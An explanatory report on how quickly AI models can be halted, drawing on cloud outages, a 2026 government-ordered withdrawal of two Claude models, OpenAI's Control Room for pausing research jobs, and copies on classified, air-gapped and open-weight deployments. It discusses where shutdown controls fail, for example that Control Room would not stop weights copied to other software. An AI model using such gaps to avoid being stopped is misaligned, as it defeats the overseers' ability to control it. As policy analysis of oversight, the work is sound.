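Late on October 19, Pacific time, one Enactor became unusually slow while it was installing a plan. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor installed one of them and began deleting the outdated ones. At that moment the slow Enactor replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked only at the start that its plan was new enough, and that was no longer true. The second Enactor then deleted the old plan, which was now in use.

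At 11:48 p.m., DynamoDB's main name in Northern Virginia had no addresses left. Two Enactors had together caused the deletion, although the spare Enactors were there to protect the directory from failures. The database was still there, but programs that looked up its name could not find it. The deletion also left the records in a state that kept every Enactor from installing another plan, so engineers had to repair the records by hand.

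Engineers identified the problem in 50 minutes and restored all the addresses by 2:25 a.m. The rest of the region took almost twelve more hours to recover because other systems had gone out of sync while DynamoDB was unreachable.

The worst trouble was in EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual machines. EC2's management software keeps a *lease* on each physical server, a record that the software is in contact with the server and may change what runs on it. The software uses DynamoDB to renew the leases every few minutes, so they began to expire during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the software tried to restore so many leases that they expired again before it could finish. Amazon had no established procedure for this. Engineers limited new requests, restarted parts of the software, and restored all the leases by 5:28 a.m.

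New virtual machines could then start, but many had no network connection because another program was working through a backlog. Automated health checks of these machines wrongly marked parts of Amazon's load-balancing service as failed and took working capacity out of use. Engineers stopped this at 9:36 a.m. by turning off automatic failover. Amazon declared the event over at 2:20 p.m., but did not restore the last clusters of Redshift, its data-analysis service, until 4:05 the next morning.

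Outside Northern Virginia, the effects were much milder. For about an hour and a half, some customers could not sign in to the website for managing their Amazon services in other regions. Redshift customers everywhere had trouble running queries with ordinary Amazon user accounts, because Redshift looked up those users' groups in Northern Virginia. DynamoDB kept working in other regions, but copies of data shared with Virginia fell behind.

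Amazon's outage is weaker evidence than Google's that one fault can stop a whole cloud, because Amazon's regions were mostly separate and shared only a few functions in Virginia. Some such arrangements were in place by 2021, when AWS's report on an earlier disruption in Northern Virginia described an internal network that hosted monitoring, authorization, internal DNS and part of EC2's control plane (AWS, 2021).

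### Claude and ChatGPT without a working login

Model services also have control planes. On March 11, 2026, routine maintenance left the main database behind Claude's app extremely slow. For almost three hours, requests on Claude.ai were slow or failed, and people could not sign in to Claude Code or renew an expiring login. Programmers who used Claude through Anthropic's API noticed nothing, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude.ai (including login issues for Claude Code)* (2026). The chips were evidently still processing requests, and the fault was in the software between some users and the model.

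The programming interface isn't always spared. Anthropic's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026) records a 78-minute outage on April 28 in which authentication errors affected the interface as well. A fault of this kind locks out the customers who share the failed check.

ChatGPT has had similar failures. On February 3, 2026, a configuration change put an unexpected type of data into a critical part of OpenAI's software, and people could not log in or hold conversations. According to OpenAI (2026), most regions were back within 51 minutes, but one took almost three hours because programs kept retrying failed requests and overloaded it. Google's outage had similarly begun with bad data and led to an overload in one region.

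Routing can fail even when logins work. On July 14, a change to ChatGPT's routing sent too much web traffic to a small part of the available capacity (OpenAI, 2026). Users got errors for 40 minutes while there was spare capacity elsewhere. OpenAI also reports a faulty routing change that cut an internal service off from user data it needed and disrupted logins, ChatGPT, and the API.

The faulty software may also belong to a company that neither developed the model nor hosts it. OpenAI (2025) reports that a networking supplier's mistake blocked ChatGPT's website for about three hours in November 2025, while the phone apps and the programming interface kept working. The supplier could block many people's access to the model but could not stop the model from running.

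| | Google Cloud | Amazon | Claude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date | June 12, 2025 | October 20, 2025 | March 11, 2026 |
| Shared part that failed | Check on incoming requests | Address records of a database | Database behind the app and logins |
| Reach | All regions | Northern Virginia, and some sign-ins and queries elsewhere | Claude.ai, and logins for two other products |
| First fault repaired | 40 minutes; Iowa recovered after up to 2 hours 40 minutes | 2 hours 37 minutes | 2 hours 54 minutes |
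| Last services recovered | About 7.5 hours | About 28 hours | 2 hours 54 minutes |
| What kept working | Existing virtual machines | Existing virtual machines | The programming interface |

### Why more regions do not help

Suppose each region is down for a share *p* of the time, for unrelated reasons, and the control plane they share is down for a share *q*. With *N* regions, the share of the time when no region can answer is roughly

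q + pᴺ

If each region is down 0.1 percent of the time, two regions will be down together for about 32 seconds a year. A control plane that fails for two hours once every ten years adds an average of 12 minutes of downtime a year. Adding a third region would nearly eliminate the 32 seconds but would not reduce the 12 minutes.

Physical failures usually stay in one place. When power and cooling failed at a data center in the Netherlands in July 2026, customers lost service for almost 15 hours, but only in one zone, according to Google Cloud (2026). A control plane fault can spread much further, because a control plane is built to apply the same decision in many places.

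Regions can share a control plane even if each has its own software. Google's regions ran separate copies of Service Control but received the same data. Amazon's regions had separate databases, but some sign-ins depended on its Virginia region. Claude runs on several companies' machines, but a fault in one database could lock out everyone who needed to log in to the app.

### Using a shared control plane to stop a model

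Google's outage suggests two estimates of how quickly a shutdown could reach every region. The policy with blank fields reached all of Google's regions within seconds, and a policy blocking a particular model could presumably have spread just as fast. The more cautious estimate is 40 minutes, which is how long the red button took to reach every region even though Google's engineers had prepared it in advance and badly wanted it to work.

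But the outages mostly blocked new requests and left existing work running. In the terms used for stopping a model, they were accidental withdrawals. Google reported no effect on existing virtual machines and other rented infrastructure, and AWS found that virtual machines started before its outage stayed healthy throughout. There were exceptions, such as when the faulty health checks led Amazon's software to shut down some of the machines behind Lambda, its service for running small programs. Still, a developer with copies of a model on rented machines could probably have kept using them, and an automated job that already had its instructions and data might have continued uninterrupted.

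BTW Media's *One policy every region* points out that applications can continue existing work when the control plane is briefly unavailable, but run into trouble when they need a new machine or a fresh credential, a digital pass that usually expires after a set time. This happened to some Redshift clusters in October 2025, when their credentials expired and Amazon's software tried to replace the machines but couldn't start new ones. During a failure on April 15, 2026, people already logged in to Claude Code could keep working for a while, but nobody else could log in, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude.ai, API, Claude Code* (2026). A long outage would therefore stop more and more work, but a dangerous job that was already running might continue for hours.

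Anyone who wants to halt a model in many regions needs a working control plane, and breaking it can even make the halt harder. When a server's lease expired in October 2025, EC2's management software needed a new lease before it could change the state of the virtual machines on that server, including shutting them down. Amazon may therefore have been unable to stop some machines in the usual way, though it could still have cut power to the servers.

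An outage also affects far more than one model. The fault in Virginia disrupted Amazon's call-center service, and callers to companies that used it heard busy tones or silence. A deliberate withdrawal, like the one the American government ordered for two Claude models in June 2026, need not disrupt other services.

How long a fault like these could keep a model offline depends mostly on whether the host wants the model running. Google and Amazon engineers began repairs immediately, and Google had bypassed the broken check in 40 minutes. If an outsider sabotaged the control plane to stop a model, the same engineers would work to undo the damage, and the outage might last only an hour or two. A host that wanted to stop the model could do so without sabotaging its own systems.

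None of these faults is known to have spread to another company's control plane. Google's bad policy could not reach Amazon's permission checks, and the database fault at Anthropic in March probably did not affect customers on Amazon Bedrock.

### What the companies changed

Google froze changes to Service Control as soon as the service recovered. It promised to copy data to all regions gradually, with time to check the data along the way. It also promised to split Service Control into parts that "fail open", so that if a check breaks, requests go through without it.

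Both promises would make accidents less harmful, but they also affect a shutdown. Once checks fail open, breaking one may let requests in instead of keeping them out. A working check could still refuse requests to a model. But if the refusal has to spread gradually, like other policy data, it will take longer to reach every region, unless Google keeps a faster route for emergencies, which its report doesn't describe.

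Amazon did less to separate its regions. It turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide, since the same hidden fault could have caused failures in other regions, and said it would fix them before turning them back on. It also promised to limit how much capacity can be removed when health checks fail, control backlogs better, and test the lease recovery process that had gone wrong. These changes should make an outage in one region smaller and shorter, but they do not include moving sign-in functions out of Virginia. Amazon does call Redshift's dependence on that region a defect, so it presumably meant to correct it.

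After a routing failure during a software rollout, OpenAI says it changed its installation process so that an upgrade can't delete routing components the service needs. It also began work to keep conversations going when some supporting services fail. ilert's *Postmortem Library* summarizes the plans OpenAI made after another incident, including better automatic failover and easier ways to move traffic between regions.

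Shared logins remain a weak point at both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's *Elevated errors affecting logins, sign-ups, and ChatGPT features* (2026) records a ChatGPT login outage on November 11, 2026, along with errors in the programming interface. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, and platform.claude.com* (2026) records trouble signing in to Claude two days later, but does not list the programming interface among the affected services. Each developer can probably still lock out most of its app's users from one place.

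## The June 2026 order that took two Claude models offline

On the evening of June 12, 2026, Anthropic withdrew its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from all its customers, on its own services and on every cloud that sold them. The US Commerce Department had ordered it to keep foreigners from using the two models. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that this was the first time the US government had used export controls to cut off a commercial AI model already in wide use. Fable 5 came back on July 1, after about 18 days.

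### From the release to the letter

Anthropic had released the models on Tuesday, June 9. Both use the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, came with strong *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that block requests that could help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive security work. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sold Fable 5 to their cloud customers.

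On Thursday night, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon was an unusual source for this warning because it hosts Claude and owns part of Anthropic.

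Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A source familiar with Anthropic also told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes. Both accounts come from Anthropic's side, possibly from the same person, and the officials quoted in these reports don't mention a deadline. If there was a deadline, it passed about three hours before the legal order arrived.

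| Eastern time, June 12 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1:00 p.m. | The government sets a 90-minute deadline, according to an Anthropic source |
| 2:30 p.m. | The reported deadline passes |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's letter |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic announces the suspension on its status page |
| 9:26 p.m. | Amazon announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access |
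| About 10 p.m. | Users have lost access to Fable 5, according to Axios |

### How the letter worked

Export controls are rules about what American companies may send abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers them and can send a single company a confidential letter requiring a license for a certain kind of transaction. This is called an "is informed" requirement. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic imposed one. The letter let the government act within a day of Amazon's warning, without publishing a new rule.

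The letter required a license for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of the two models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This covered both sending a model out of the United States and releasing it to a foreign national inside the country, which the law calls a *deemed export*. For example, under the law, an engineer in Boston who hands controlled blueprints to a French colleague has exported them to France. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* cites a Bloomberg report that the letter threatened criminal charges.

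It is doubtful that answering a prompt counts as an export. Harvard Law Review points out that a user receives only the model's answer, not its weights or source code. The bureau has said that potential access to a technology is not a "release", and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The letter also cited a provision about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter applied to every foreign national.

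The government might reply that access can leak the technology through *distillation*, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because the rules on deemed exports exclude finished programs, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from them.

The government would have a stronger case for controlling the weights, since giving someone the weights probably does release technology. Such an order would affect hosting because every copy running abroad needs the weights. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the June letter on June 23. The government lifted the controls a week later, probably before any court had ruled on them.

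### Why everyone lost access

The order took effect immediately and covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those who worked at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company suspended the models for everyone because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

An online account may have an email address, a payment card and a rough location, but none of these proves citizenship. Blocking requests from abroad would have been much easier, but a German student in Chicago could still have used the model. Even a passport check would have blocked too many people, because the rules don't count lawful residents of the United States as foreign nationals.

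Business customers made the problem harder. A company might buy Claude through Amazon and build it into a product with thousands of users. Amazon knows which company holds the account, but usually not who is using the product. To keep the models running for Americans only, Anthropic would have needed every such company to check its users' nationality that evening.

A developer that already knew its users' nationality could have complied with the same letter by blocking only foreigners and kept the model running for American customers. The June withdrawal was so broad partly because Anthropic had no way to narrow it, so a similar order in the future might cut off far fewer users.

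### Who switched the models off

Anthropic announced the suspension of its app and programming interface about three and a half hours after the letter, according to IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). Amazon said in a notice 36 minutes later that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to Pingoru. Amazon carried out the withdrawal on Bedrock because it operates Claude there.

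These are the times when the companies announced the shutoff, and the actual changes may have come somewhat earlier or later. According to Axios, users had lost Fable 5 within about four hours and 40 minutes of the letter. The technical work may have taken only a small part of that time, since Anthropic's managers and lawyers first had to read the letter and decide how to comply. A new policy can reach every region of a cloud within seconds, as happened in Google's 2025 outage.

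Google and Microsoft don't seem to have published the times of their shutoffs. But on June 30 Anthropic promised to restore access on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, so the models had evidently gone offline on all three. Google probably blocked the models at Anthropic's request. On Foundry, Anthropic runs the inference and could have stopped it without Microsoft's help.

The withdrawal also affected companies that build Claude into their own products. GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, offers Fable 5 in its Copilot coding assistant. It suspended the model there the same day, after Anthropic's announcement (GitHub, 2026).

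| Service | Who cut off access | When the shutoff became public | When Fable 5 returned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's app and interface | Anthropic | June 12, 8:50 p.m. | July 1 |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon, at Anthropic's request | June 12, 9:26 p.m. | July 1, by 2:50 a.m. |
| Google Cloud | Probably Google | No known time | After the controls ended; date unclear |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic or Microsoft | No known time | After the controls ended; date unclear |
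| GitHub Copilot | GitHub | June 12 | July 1 |

One letter to one company therefore took the models off every cloud that sold them. As far as is publicly known, the government sent no separate orders to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and no other government had to agree. Customers had to use a different model, whereas if Amazon had acted alone, they might have been able to keep using the same models through another cloud.

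Anthropic's cooperation made this possible, but it did not come at first. White House adviser David Sacks says officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Anthropic was able to block the models at 1 p.m. but chose not to until it received a legal order. About nine hours passed between the reported call and the loss of access, and the disagreement took up roughly half of that time. In a faster-moving emergency, a dispute like this could be a bigger obstacle to a shutdown than the technical work.

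Anthropic had strong reasons to comply with the letter. It faced penalties, and it had confidentially filed to go public earlier that month. A company with less to lose might have kept the model online while it went to court.

### Whether the order was justified

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain or use the models, according to Freifeld's description of a copy of the letter seen by Reuters. An administration official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defenses. Sacks said the government had acted reluctantly, after Amodei refused to deal with a jailbreak that a trusted partner had found.

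Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it revealed no capability that other models lacked. In the Amazon report, Fable 5 found several software flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the exploit test, every model it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and also thought the government had overreacted.

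Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but its test is specific and other researchers could repeat it. The government has not published comparable evidence. Nolan cites a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish the basis for that suspicion. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better case about this jailbreak. That doesn't settle whether the government should be able to withdraw a model quickly. Anthropic itself says the government should have that power, under a law with a clear and fair process.

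### How the models came back

Mythos 5 returned first, even though it had fewer safeguards. On June 26 the government approved it for a limited set of American organizations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Approving a short list of organizations was presumably easier than checking the nationality of millions of users.

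Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30 in a letter to Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. Mythos 5 remained limited to the approved organizations.

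Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on July 1 and promised that the clouds would follow "as quickly as possible". Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes a successful request at 2:50 a.m. Eastern time the same day, using a profile that keeps processing in the United States. Requests through the global profile failed. One of the errors concerned a data storage setting, but the tester couldn't determine why the requests failed.

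Amazon had also expanded the model's availability. On June 10 its systems listed Fable 5 as active in two regions, Northern Virginia and Stockholm. On July 1 they listed it in five regions, three in the United States plus Ireland and Tokyo. These lists don't prove that each region had a running copy, but Amazon was clearly no less prepared to serve the model after the withdrawal than before it.

### What the withdrawal left in place

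The order did not halt or remove the models. Amazon could serve Fable 5 again within hours of the announcement because the weights still existed and it had access to suitable machines.

Some copies of Fable 5 probably kept running during the 18 days. Anthropic was developing the new classifier, and researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards, which would be hard to do properly without the model. The order addressed a concern about foreign users and restricted only foreign nationals, so Anthropic's American employees could apparently keep using the model.

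The machines also kept serving other models. GitHub said that Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 were unaffected, but Opus 4.8 had elevated errors beginning 73 minutes after Anthropic's suspension notice, according to IsDown's incident list (2026). Users who had lost Fable 5 may have overloaded Opus 4.8, but it had similar trouble on other days that week, so the timing could be a coincidence.

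Microsoft also expanded its Claude offering while Fable 5 was offline, according to Virtualization Review's *As Fable, Mythos Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026). Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) show that Google began selling another new model, Claude Sonnet 5, on June 30. An inspector watching a data center's power use during those weeks might not have been able to tell that two models were offline.

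The hosts had little reason to resist. Amazon had reported the jailbreak itself, and all three clouds could keep earning money from other models. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it. No one had to search for copies outside the companies' control. The case therefore gives no evidence about what would happen if a host refused to withdraw a model, or if someone secretly kept a copy available.

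The order may also have made a future one less effective. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe said that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it, and British politicians made similar complaints. If these countries respond by building models and data centers outside American control, a US order will apply to fewer of the world's most capable models.

### OpenAI's system for stopping its own jobs

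OpenAI has built a system called Control Room for dealing with a model that misbehaves inside its developer's own systems, a problem the June order did not address. It can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. The system is one of the safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's November 18, 2026 post about how the company handles models from training to release.

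Control Room covers research jobs, such as training runs, tests of new models and data processing that uses a model. OpenAI says it connects every research job that uses inference. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese report on the announcement, gives a slightly narrower scope, covering all research jobs that involve frontier models, and reports that OpenAI is still extending the system to other research.

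According to the same report, monitoring models read the reasoning and actions of the model being trained or tested. If they find a problem, they can alert staff or pause the job themselves by sending its identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests more output from the model, the inference software checks whether the job still has permission to run and rejects the request if Control Room has stopped it.

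The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, which lets the software briefly reuse a recent permission instead of checking with Control Room at every step. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate. The 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives the order, so they exclude the time people or monitoring models need to notice a problem. The figure is therefore not directly comparable with the hours the June withdrawal took, which included a legal decision.

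Control Room also *fails closed*. If it breaks down, or someone turns it off or tampers with it, the inference software refuses all requests that depend on it until Control Room works again. Google promised the opposite after its 2025 outage, but OpenAI's choice makes sense for risky research, where an unnecessary pause does much less harm than a model that nobody can stop. However, an ordinary software fault could also interrupt all of the company's frontier research.

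Control Room stops a job without necessarily switching off the chips or deleting anything. It also depends on the inference software checking for permission, so it would probably have no effect on weights copied to a machine with different software.

The 35-second system does not cover ChatGPT or OpenAI's other public services. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) also ties the figure to research. OpenAI says its public services run on a more centralized setup that already has ways to take a model offline in an emergency, but it gives no comparable shutdown time for them.

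Control Room's stated scope is OpenAI's research infrastructure, so it also excludes the copies that Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer to their own customers. To withdraw GPT-6 Astra from Bedrock, OpenAI would still have to ask Amazon to block it, as Anthropic did for its own models in June.

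## Copies the developer does not operate

Amazon can block a model for all its customers when the developer asks, but some copies can't be stopped this way. The American military has run Claude on classified networks that Anthropic cannot access, some of Google's customers can run Gemini with no internet connection, and anyone with enough chips can run Kimi K3 without telling Moonshot. To stop one of these copies, somebody has to persuade or force the organization that holds the weights to shut it down, and nobody has a full list of the organizations that hold Kimi K3's weights.

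### The order to stop using Claude

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has had access to special models called Claude Gov through other companies' platforms. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. The monitor can't block anything and Anthropic can't read the scores, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of two lawsuits Anthropic brought against the government.

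The lawsuits grew out of a dispute over Anthropic's terms, which barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months. Four days later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a *supply chain risk*, a legal label for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. A Pentagon memo then gave all its departments 180 days, until about September 1, to remove Anthropic's products from their systems and networks.

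Civilian agencies acted much faster:

| Agency | Time allowed | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Office of Personnel Management | None | Blocked access on February 27 |
| General Services Administration | None | Announced an immediate suspension on its AI service on February 27 |
| Veterans Affairs | None | Suspended access on March 3 |
| Treasury | None | Claude unavailable by the end of that week |
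| Pentagon | 180 days | Apparently still removing Claude on September 25 |

Most of the civilian cutoffs were withdrawals. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, ordered firewall blocks, which stop employees' requests from reaching Claude but delete nothing. The Pentagon had a harder job because its staff and contractors had built Claude into their work. Trade associations for government contractors told the court that the orders had disrupted their members' "workflows" and that some companies would have to redesign what they sold to the military.

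The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model in April, according to news reports that the court cites. That was about six weeks after the memo ordered Anthropic's products removed.

### Two courts and an unfinished removal

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had invoked two different laws. In California, a judge suspended the government's orders on March 26 but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means. In Washington, an appeals court refused on April 8 to pause the supply-chain risk designation made under the second law (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026).

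On August 27, exactly six months after Trump's order, the California judge ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. A week later, a Pentagon official said Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The Washington court upheld the designation two to one on September 25. The majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was part of Hegseth's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

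The September decision let the Pentagon "continue to remove" Claude, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The removal was therefore apparently unfinished more than three weeks after the deadline. The lawsuits may explain part of the delay, so the case gives only a rough idea of how long an uncontested removal takes. As an outsider, Anthropic cannot see into those networks, so only the Pentagon and its contractors could provide evidence that the last copy was gone.

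### What Anthropic can do to a classified copy

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, had justified the designation partly by warning that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic answered that it had no way to do so. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the Washington court in April, describes a model on a secure government network as having "no back door or remote kill switch".

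Anthropic hands the finished Claude model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then test the model, partly by comparing its answers with those of people and with earlier results. If the Pentagon approves the model, it goes onto a network that Anthropic can't log in to. From then on, Anthropic can't see the prompts, change the weights, send updates or stop the program. To change Claude, it has to train a new model, which must pass the same tests. Anthropic engineers with security clearances can work on a deployed copy only with the Pentagon's permission and under its supervision.

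Anthropic wanted the court to believe this, since it was defending itself against the charge that it might be a saboteur. The government had just as strong a reason to prove the opposite but did not. At a hearing in March, its lawyer did not dispute that Anthropic was unable to alter deployed copies, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. Michael later submitted a declaration listing ways Anthropic could still affect its models after delivery. But in August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that Anthropic "undisputedly" had no backdoor access.

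The government's remaining worry was what Anthropic might build into a model before handing it over. At the May appeal hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting aside the "kill switch in real time" and turned to the Pentagon's concern that the model was unpredictable, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In September, Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design.

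If Anthropic discovered that a model on a classified network was dangerous, it could warn the Pentagon and offer help, but it couldn't switch the model off. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worked because Anthropic and the cloud companies could block their customers' access. A similar order to Anthropic would not affect a copy on a classified network unless the Pentagon also decided to act.

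A remote switch would close that gap, but the Pentagon has good reasons not to want one. An enemy might find it and use it during a war, and Michael's warning shows how officials regard even a friendly supplier with that power. Military copies will probably continue to have no switch that the developer controls.

Anthropic could still exert influence by refusing to supply newer models. Its old copies would then gradually fall behind. A speaker at the May hearing said that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today". Refusing would be useful in a contract dispute, but it would work too slowly to help in an emergency.

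### Gemini on a customer's own machines

Non-military customers can also run a closed model beyond its developer's reach. Google sells a version of its cloud, Google Distributed Cloud, that runs in the customer's own building on anything from one server to hundreds of racks. Gemini is available on it. Customers can buy the NVIDIA machines from Google or another seller, according to Shirodkar's *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on premises*. Google may therefore own neither the building nor the chips.

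SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* reports that the early customers included three Singapore government agencies and the Japanese telecommunications company KDDI. Customers can choose a connected version or an *air-gapped* one, which has no link to the internet or to Google. Agencies with secret or very sensitive files often want an air gap because it leaves hackers on the internet with no route to the machines.

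Google's documentation describes how staff bring the software into an isolated building. They download it on a machine with internet access, copy it to a portable device such as an external hard drive or thumb drive, carry the device inside and load the files onto a computer there. They then calculate a *checksum*, a short code that would almost certainly differ if anything in the files had changed. If the code matches the one Google supplied, they can install the software. Someone presumably has to repeat these steps for each update, and a new version of Gemini probably arrives the same way.

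If Google withdrew a Gemini model from its public cloud because of a newly discovered danger, copies on air-gapped racks would almost certainly keep running, at least for a while, because no instruction from Google could reach them. Managing the machines and the services on them requires no connection to Google, and Google's datasheet describes the system as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity".

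A license could still stop such a copy if it had an end date that the software enforced. The software would refuse to run after that date until someone carried in a new license. If licenses last *L* days and customers renew them at evenly spread times, then after Google stops issuing renewals

average time until a copy stops = L / 2

longest time until a copy stops = L

The average copy would run for another six months with annual licenses, or about 15 days with monthly ones. Short licenses work like the permission checks in OpenAI's Control Room, except that the delay is days instead of seconds.

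It is unclear whether air-gapped Gemini has an enforced end date. A permanently disconnected system could still have one, since customers could bring in new licenses on a drive. But the software would have to rely on the machine's clock, which a determined customer might set back unless the hardware prevents it. A missed renewal could also shut down a police or defense system when it is needed, so the customers who insist on an air gap are likely to resist short licenses.

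Without an enforced end date, Google could rely only on its contract. It could end technical support, withhold new versions and sue. It could also ask the customer to delete the model, and a customer that is a government agency might well agree if warned of a serious danger. If that failed, someone with authority over the building would have to turn the machines off. Connected systems should be easier to stop because Google can send them an instruction, but a customer could unplug the network cable. Whether the software would then stop depends on whether it needs regular permission from Google to keep running.

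### How many companies host Kimi K3

Google presumably knows which customers it has given Gemini to, but Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights and so cannot know who has them. The best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by some months, so Kimi K3 is mainly useful here as an example of why a developer cannot count the copies of a model once its weights are public.

At least two companies, Moonshot of China and Lambda of the United States, offer or run Kimi K3 on their machines. The true number of commercial hosts is almost certainly higher. NVIDIA and the makers of vLLM have published instructions for running the model, so any cloud company with suitable chips can set up a copy. Chinese models are also in strong demand. According to The News' *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead*, models from Moonshot, Alibaba and other Chinese companies dominate the usage rankings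 on Hugging Face, where people download models, and OpenRouter, which connects users to many hosts.

A researcher could count the companies that advertise Kimi K3, but many copies of open-weight models never appear in a catalog. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American companies' machines, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). One of them helps an assistant handle roughly 80,000 guest and host interactions a day. Airbnb had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer, so Alibaba has no Airbnb account to close. The company that owns the machines may know only that Airbnb is renting chips.

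In November 2026, the chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China reported that Chinese open-weight models were already in wide use in the American economy, but that much of this use was hard to track (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product that it sells to other companies, which may not know which model they are using.

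Some newer Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. This gives the developer a legal claim against a company that ignores the terms, but no way to shut down the company's copy. Safeguards inside the model also offer little protection. The chairmen write that someone can remove them from the newest model from the Chinese developer Zhipu for a few thousand dollars of computing.

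A worldwide halt of Kimi K3 is conceivable if governments track the AI servers that can run it. Removing the model is much less likely to succeed, because the weights would have to be erased from every drive that holds them.

The arithmetic shows how fast they fall. Suppose *n* organizations have the weights and each one, independently, deletes every copy with probability *p*. The chance that no copy survives is

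pⁿ

| Organizations with the weights | Chance of full removal if each is 99% likely to comply | If each is 99.9% likely to comply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

A law can push many organizations to comply at once, so real organizations don't decide independently. But if even one government or criminal group wants to keep the model, the chance of full removal is close to zero, however many others obey. A developer that keeps its weights with a few hosts is in the top row. After Moonshot published Kimi K3, the number of holders could grow with every download.

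### Italy's order against DeepSeek

Italy has already acted against the company behind an open-weight model. In January 2025, the chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek was downloaded millions of times in a few days. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante (2025), asked the two companies that provided it how they handled personal data and found their reply entirely unsatisfactory. The companies said that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them.

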